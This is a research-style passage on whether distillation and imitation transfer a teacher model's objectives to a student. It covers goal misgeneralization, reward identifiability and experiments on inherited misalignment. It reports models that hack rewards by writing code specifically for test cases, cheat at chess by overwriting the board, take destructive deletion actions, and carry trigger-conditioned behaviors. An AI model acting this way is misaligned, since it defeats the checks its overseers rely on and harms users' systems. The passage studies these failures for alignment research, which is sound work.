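Two programs can take the same steps to a red door in a maze. One looks up each step in a table that lists a direction for every square, and nothing in the table represents the door or compares routes. The other plans by working out where each step would lead and choosing the shortest route to the door. Only the planning program has an objective in the sense used here. If someone moves the door, the planning program goes to the new position, while the table still leads to the old one.

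*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and calls what it optimizes for its mesa-objective. The paper defines a system's behavioral objective as the objective a perfect observer would infer from its actions. An observer could infer a behavioral objective for the lookup table, even though it has no mesa-objective.

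*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Its case study is a language model that navigates a grid toward a goal square. The researchers decoded a coarse map from the model's activations, showing the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This supports premise 1 for an assigned goal in a very simple world, but whether the premise holds for most supervisors in actual use remains an open question.

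### The red door and the nearest door

Suppose a supervisor always walks to the red door, and in every training maze the red door is also the nearest. "Go to the red door" and "go to the nearest door" then prescribe the same steps. If you initially consider the first objective three times as likely as the second, the odds are still three to one after a million training mazes, because both objectives predict every step equally well. In a new maze with the red door five steps to the left and a blue door two steps to the right, a single step can distinguish the objectives, because the first requires going left and the second requires going right.

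*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralization as the case where a system acts as if it were maximizing some reward R′ in both the training environments and the new ones, but this coincides with maximizing the intended reward R only in the training environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition from reinforcement learning to any kind of learning. It also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise its failure might only be incompetence.

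A supervisor that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective than a perfect one. For example, a supervisor stands at square 2 of a corridor with a red door at square 0 and a blue door at square 5. Its objective is either to reach the red door or to reach any door. Reaching a door that counts is worth 1 if it takes one step, and each further step multiplies the value by 0.9. Going left is worth 0.9 under both objectives. A step to the right leaves the red door three steps away and the blue door two, so it is worth 0.73 if only the red door counts and 0.81 if either door does. The mistake therefore lowers the value by 0.17 under the first objective and by 0.09 under the second.

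If the supervisor is Boltzmann-rational, it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta A}$, where A is the value of an action relative to the best one. The more value a mistake loses, the less often the supervisor makes it. With β = 10, it steps right 15% of the time if its objective is to reach the red door and 29% of the time if its objective is to reach any door. A hundred visits to this square would usually be enough to tell the two objectives apart, even though the red door is the nearest.

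### What behavior reveals about rewards

Inferring a reward from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for this and showed that any observed behavior is optimal under many different rewards, including a reward of zero for everything. To choose among these rewards, they suggested picking the one under which the observed behavior most clearly beats the alternatives. The reward chosen this way is not guaranteed to be the supervisor's.

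*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what remains undetermined about a reward function even with unlimited evidence. The table lists three of its results.

| What the supervisor reveals | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the best actions the same |
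| Boltzmann-rational actions in every state | Potential shaping, and redistribution among an action's possible outcomes |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between any two possible stretches of behavior | Only the rewards of impossible events |

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor (0.9 in the corridor) and $\Phi$ is any function of the state. These additions cancel along a route except at its ends, so the best actions stay the same in every environment and the ambiguity is harmless.

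Redistributing reward among an action's outcomes can preserve the action's expected value in one environment but change it in another. Suppose that pressing a button opens a red door or a blue door, each with probability one half. Pressing it has an expected value of 0.5 whether the reward is 1 for red and 0 for blue or the reverse. In a building where the button always opens the red door, pressing it is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, the inferred reward can give that action any expected value. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

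Supervisors also don't visit every state. A perfect supervisor's actions are consistent with almost any reward in the states it never enters, as long as that reward doesn't make entering them worthwhile. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, and other papers find that observing the supervisor in several different environments reduces the ambiguity. In the example of the two doors, this means adding mazes where the red door isn't the nearest.

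### Objectives that no new maze can separate

All of these results assume that we know how the supervisor turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a procedure that turns any reward into behavior. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behavior from that reward. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behavior.

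Suppose a person in a maze always walks to the red door. The obvious explanation is that the person wants to reach it and plans well. Another is that the person wants to avoid it but always chooses the worst route for doing so. Both explanations predict the same steps in every maze, so watching the person in more mazes can't show which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Turning a pair (p, R) into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the opposite pair is about as simple. Some degenerate pairs should even be simpler than the sensible explanation, because they add almost nothing to a bare description of the behavior. One such pair gives a reward of 1 to every action the person actually takes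 and uses a planner that considers only the next action. This part of the argument is semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

The ambiguity doesn't affect a student that only imitates, because every compatible pair of reward and planner produces the same behavior. It matters when a student infers a reward and then pursues it with a better planner than its supervisor's. With the reversed reward, such a student would avoid the red door. Weak-to-strong training has to account for this case because the student is meant to be more capable than its supervisor.

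### From equal outputs to an equal objective

The identifiability theorems give some support to Premise 3. They imply that a tanh network that seeks the red door and one that seeks the nearest door can't produce exactly the same numbers throughout a region of inputs, even if they always choose the same steps there. But the difference between their outputs may be much smaller than the error at which training stops, and the theorems don't cover transformers. Students distilled from language models have kept recognizable versions of some of their teachers' circuits and lost others.

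Premise 4 can fail even when the intended objective fits the training data perfectly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an experiment by Langosco and others in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, each of which took one key. In training, boxes outnumbered keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent still collected many more keys than it could use. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates this kind of failure to ambiguous rewards, because an agent may learn to pursue the wrong feature of an environment when two features occur together in training. The agent in the experiment learned from rewards instead of a supervisor's outputs, so the result is indirect evidence about imitation.

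A student may fail to learn a well-meaning teacher's objective for the same reasons it may fail to learn a deceptive teacher's. Suppose a teacher aims to inform its users, and its most informative answers in the training data are also the most pleasing. The student could learn to please users instead, and nobody would notice until the most pleasing answer to some question wasn't the most informative. Better planning can make this worse because it lets the student pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

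### Human supervisors

A network can't copy a person's internal units, because brains and artificial networks have no matching units or shared starting weights. Premise 3 therefore fails for human supervisors, and a student can share a person's objective only by inferring it from behavior. But people make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting, holding false beliefs, and weighing losses more heavily than gains. Treating these mistakes as Boltzmann noise can lead to wrong inferences about what people want.

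A person who rates pairs of answers may often prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, either because they value confidence for its own sake or because they value accuracy and mistake confidence for it. The ratings would be the same under either explanation, and so would the behavior of a student that can't check the facts any better than the rater. A more capable student would know which answers were correct, so its behavior would depend on which explanation it had adopted.

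Ratings can in theory reveal more than demonstrations, as the table of results shows, but only if the rater's mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. If the rater makes no mistakes, comparisons reveal only which behavior the rater prefers, not by how much.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring people's objectives requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which behavior alone can't supply. They note that people often agree when they judge each other irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. A model pretrained on human writing may have learned them too. It would then be much better at guessing people's objectives than a program with only a preference for simplicity, but the crucial information would come from pretraining, and training on the supervisor's labels would only use it.

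### Misaligned teachers and harmless text

An AI supervisor can share its starting weights with the student, which gives imitation another way to pass on the supervisor's objectives. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied how misalignment, here the tendency to give harmful or untruthful answers, passes from teacher to student in this setting. They used Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They sorted prompts into 12 categories by combining three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and fine-tuned each teacher on harmful responses from one category. The student started from the same aligned model as the teacher. It learned from the teacher's text (supervised fine-tuning), from the teacher's full probabilities on that text (off-policy distillation),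 or from text it wrote itself, for which the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen (on-policy distillation).

The training prompts were harmless, and another model removed misaligned responses from the teacher's text. In the tests with Llama, the teachers gave misaligned answers to 83% of the evaluation prompts on average, compared with 7% for the original model. The students reached 58% with supervised fine-tuning, 72% with off-policy distillation and 67% with on-policy distillation, where they never saw text written by the teacher. In a separate test of on-policy distillation, removing the student's misaligned responses before each update made no difference.

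The amount of transfer depended on the data. When the prompts were math problems, students' rates were only 25% to 32%, even though each pass through the data had six times as many examples.

To separate the teacher's influence from that of the text, the researchers had one model write the responses and another supply the probabilities. They used two Qwen models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summarization. The table shows how often the resulting students gave misaligned answers.

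| Teacher supplying probabilities | Model that wrote the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summarization | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65% | 26% | 75% | 45% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summarization | 62% | 27% | 76% | 43% |
| Sports summarization | Medical tutoring | 5% | 20% | 21% | 6% |
| Sports summarization | Sports summarization | 9% | 25% | 22% | 11% |

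Changing the writer shifted the average rate by one to four percentage points, while changing the teacher shifted it by 35 to 40. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data determine how much the student acquires.

They also trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher. All three methods brought the students close to the original model's level of alignment, whereas misaligned teachers had passed on only part of their misalignment. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made alignment easier to restore than to remove. Good behavior can therefore transfer easily, at least to a student that had it before.

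### Removing the bad examples

Imitation seems to pass on more than the examples show. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Askin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of realistic training pipelines by MacDiarmid and others, in which filtering out the reward-hacking episodes did not remove later misalignment.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one test case was wrong, and a system prompt that urged it to pass the tests at any cost. It cheated in 28% of its answers by writing code specifically for the tests. They kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the system prompt in during training,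 it cheated less.

The filtered examples still contained readable clues in the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and in about a third the model stated an intention to pass them. Honest solutions with such reasoning also led to more cheating in other OpenAI models than the same solutions did when the original prompt was kept, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on a shared starting point. Written reasoning can reveal more about how a supervisor chooses its outputs than the final answers do, which supports premise 2. But the study measured cheating on one kind of problem, not a general objective.

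Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts. They had it write plans for tasks that called for no deletion, discarded every plan with a destructive word or tool, and trained students on the rest. In a simulated system where their commands took effect, the students permanently destroyed something in 34% of episodes, compared with 6% for the original model and 11% for students of a teacher trained in the same format to choose reversible actions.

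### Traits or objectives

One objection is that all these experiments measure traits rather than objectives. A model that often gives harmful advice may not be trying to harm anyone, and a model that deletes files may only have a different default behavior.

Several results support the objection. When the instructions forbade deletion, the students of Dang and colleagues almost always complied, and in nearly all tests they took destructive actions 0% to 3% of the time. A changed default would explain this, although an agent that hid its objective might also comply. Amjith and colleagues trained students of cat-hating teachers, and these students still tended to name cats as an animal they loved. When they helped an image generator interpret prompts, it drew more cats whether the prompt asked for a loved or a hated animal. Students of cat-loving teachers had the same effect. A topic can't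 guide actions without a direction, such as love or hate, so it isn't an objective by itself.

Objectives also show themselves through conditional behavior, since the same end requires different actions in different situations. Conditional behavior has transferred less reliably than general tendencies:

- Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase, and its students acquired nothing. The teacher's own training may have been too weak, however.
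- *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on sampled text acquired little of a teacher's habit of refusing requests that contained a trigger. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities acquired substantially more.
- In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name. After training on its number lists with its probabilities, students did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. With sampled numbers alone, a student needed 50 times as many lists and reached 17% at best.

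The strongest evidence against the objection is a chess experiment in *Beyond Owls*. The researchers used a steering vector to make a Qwen model cheat at a game it could win only by tampering with the software, such as by overwriting the board. Students trained on the steered model's probabilities for number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and at most 7% for control students. The students trained on the steered model won 43% of their games. Cheating successfully takes several steps toward a result, so it is closer to pursuing an objective than naming an animal is. But the original model already cheated sometimes, so the students may only have become more willing to use a strategy they knew. The researchers didn't test for scheming or for a general drive to obtain rewards, because both are hard to produce and measure reliably.

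### A student that doesn't have to infer anything

But a student that starts near its teacher need not infer an objective from behavior. By the one-step theorem, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student partly toward the teacher's weights. If the teacher's objective is encoded in the difference between those weights and the shared starting weights, the student may acquire some of it even if no output reveals it. Dang and colleagues similarly suggest that models with nearby weights may share behaviors that the training text never expresses.

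Suppose a network scores each door by adding c if the door is red and d if it is the nearest, then goes to the door with the highest score. Teacher and student both start with c = d = 0. Fine-tuning gives the teacher c = 1 and d = 0, so it goes to red doors. In the training mazes, one door is both red and nearest, so its score is c + d. The student trains until this score equals the teacher's, which is 1. Gradient descent changes c and d by the same amount, so the student ends with c = d = 0.5. The student's weights have moved closer to the teacher's, but when one door is red and another is nearest, it gives both the same score.

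Now suppose the student also matches an output that has no apparent connection with doors, such as the score of a particular number in a list. This output depends on the same weights and equals 2c + d, which is 2 for the teacher. Only c = 1 and d = 0 give the right values for both outputs, so the student acquires the teacher's objective. In a student with a different internal structure, the number's score might equal c + 2d. Matching the same two values would then give c = 0 and d = 1, and this student would seek the nearest door.

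A student with the same starting weights and structure as its teacher can therefore pick up parts of the teacher's change without inferring the objective, but only the parts that affect the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. If the objective was already in the shared starting weights, the student has it before training and only needs to keep it. The example stores each objective in a single weight. Nobody knows whether language models store objectives in a form that small weight changes can pass on in this way.

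### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate traits from objectives, researchers could train two teachers from the same base model, one to seek red doors and the other to seek the nearest door. They would check that the teachers take the same steps in ordinary mazes but different steps in mazes where the red door isn't the nearest.

If the students trained only on steps from ordinary mazes, both would receive identical data and, with the same starting weights and settings, would become identical. Any difference between the teachers has to reach the students through the teachers' exact probabilities or through outputs other than these steps. Following Askin and colleagues, the researchers could use one fixed set of texts, such as number lists, and train each student on its own teacher's probabilities for those texts. They would also train students from a different base model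 on the same probabilities.

If a student has to infer the objective from what the teacher does in ordinary mazes, both students should choose the same door in new mazes, the one their base model favors. If starting from the teacher's base model passes on the objective, each student should choose its own teacher's door, and students from a different base model should do this much less often.

A student that goes to the red door could still just be attracted to red. To test this, the researchers could block the direct route, so that the student first has to walk away from the door or fetch a key, and place red objects elsewhere in the maze. A student that only favors red should often stop at the objects, while one that seeks the red door should find the detour. The researchers could also look for an internal representation of the target in both networks, as in the grid-world study, and change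 it to point to another door. If teacher and student both then planned routes to the new door, this would be much stronger evidence of a shared objective than matching choices alone.

The experiment would need plenty of data and the teacher's full probabilities, since conditional behavior has transferred poorly without them. A failure to transfer in a small test would be weak evidence that imitation doesn't pass on objectives.
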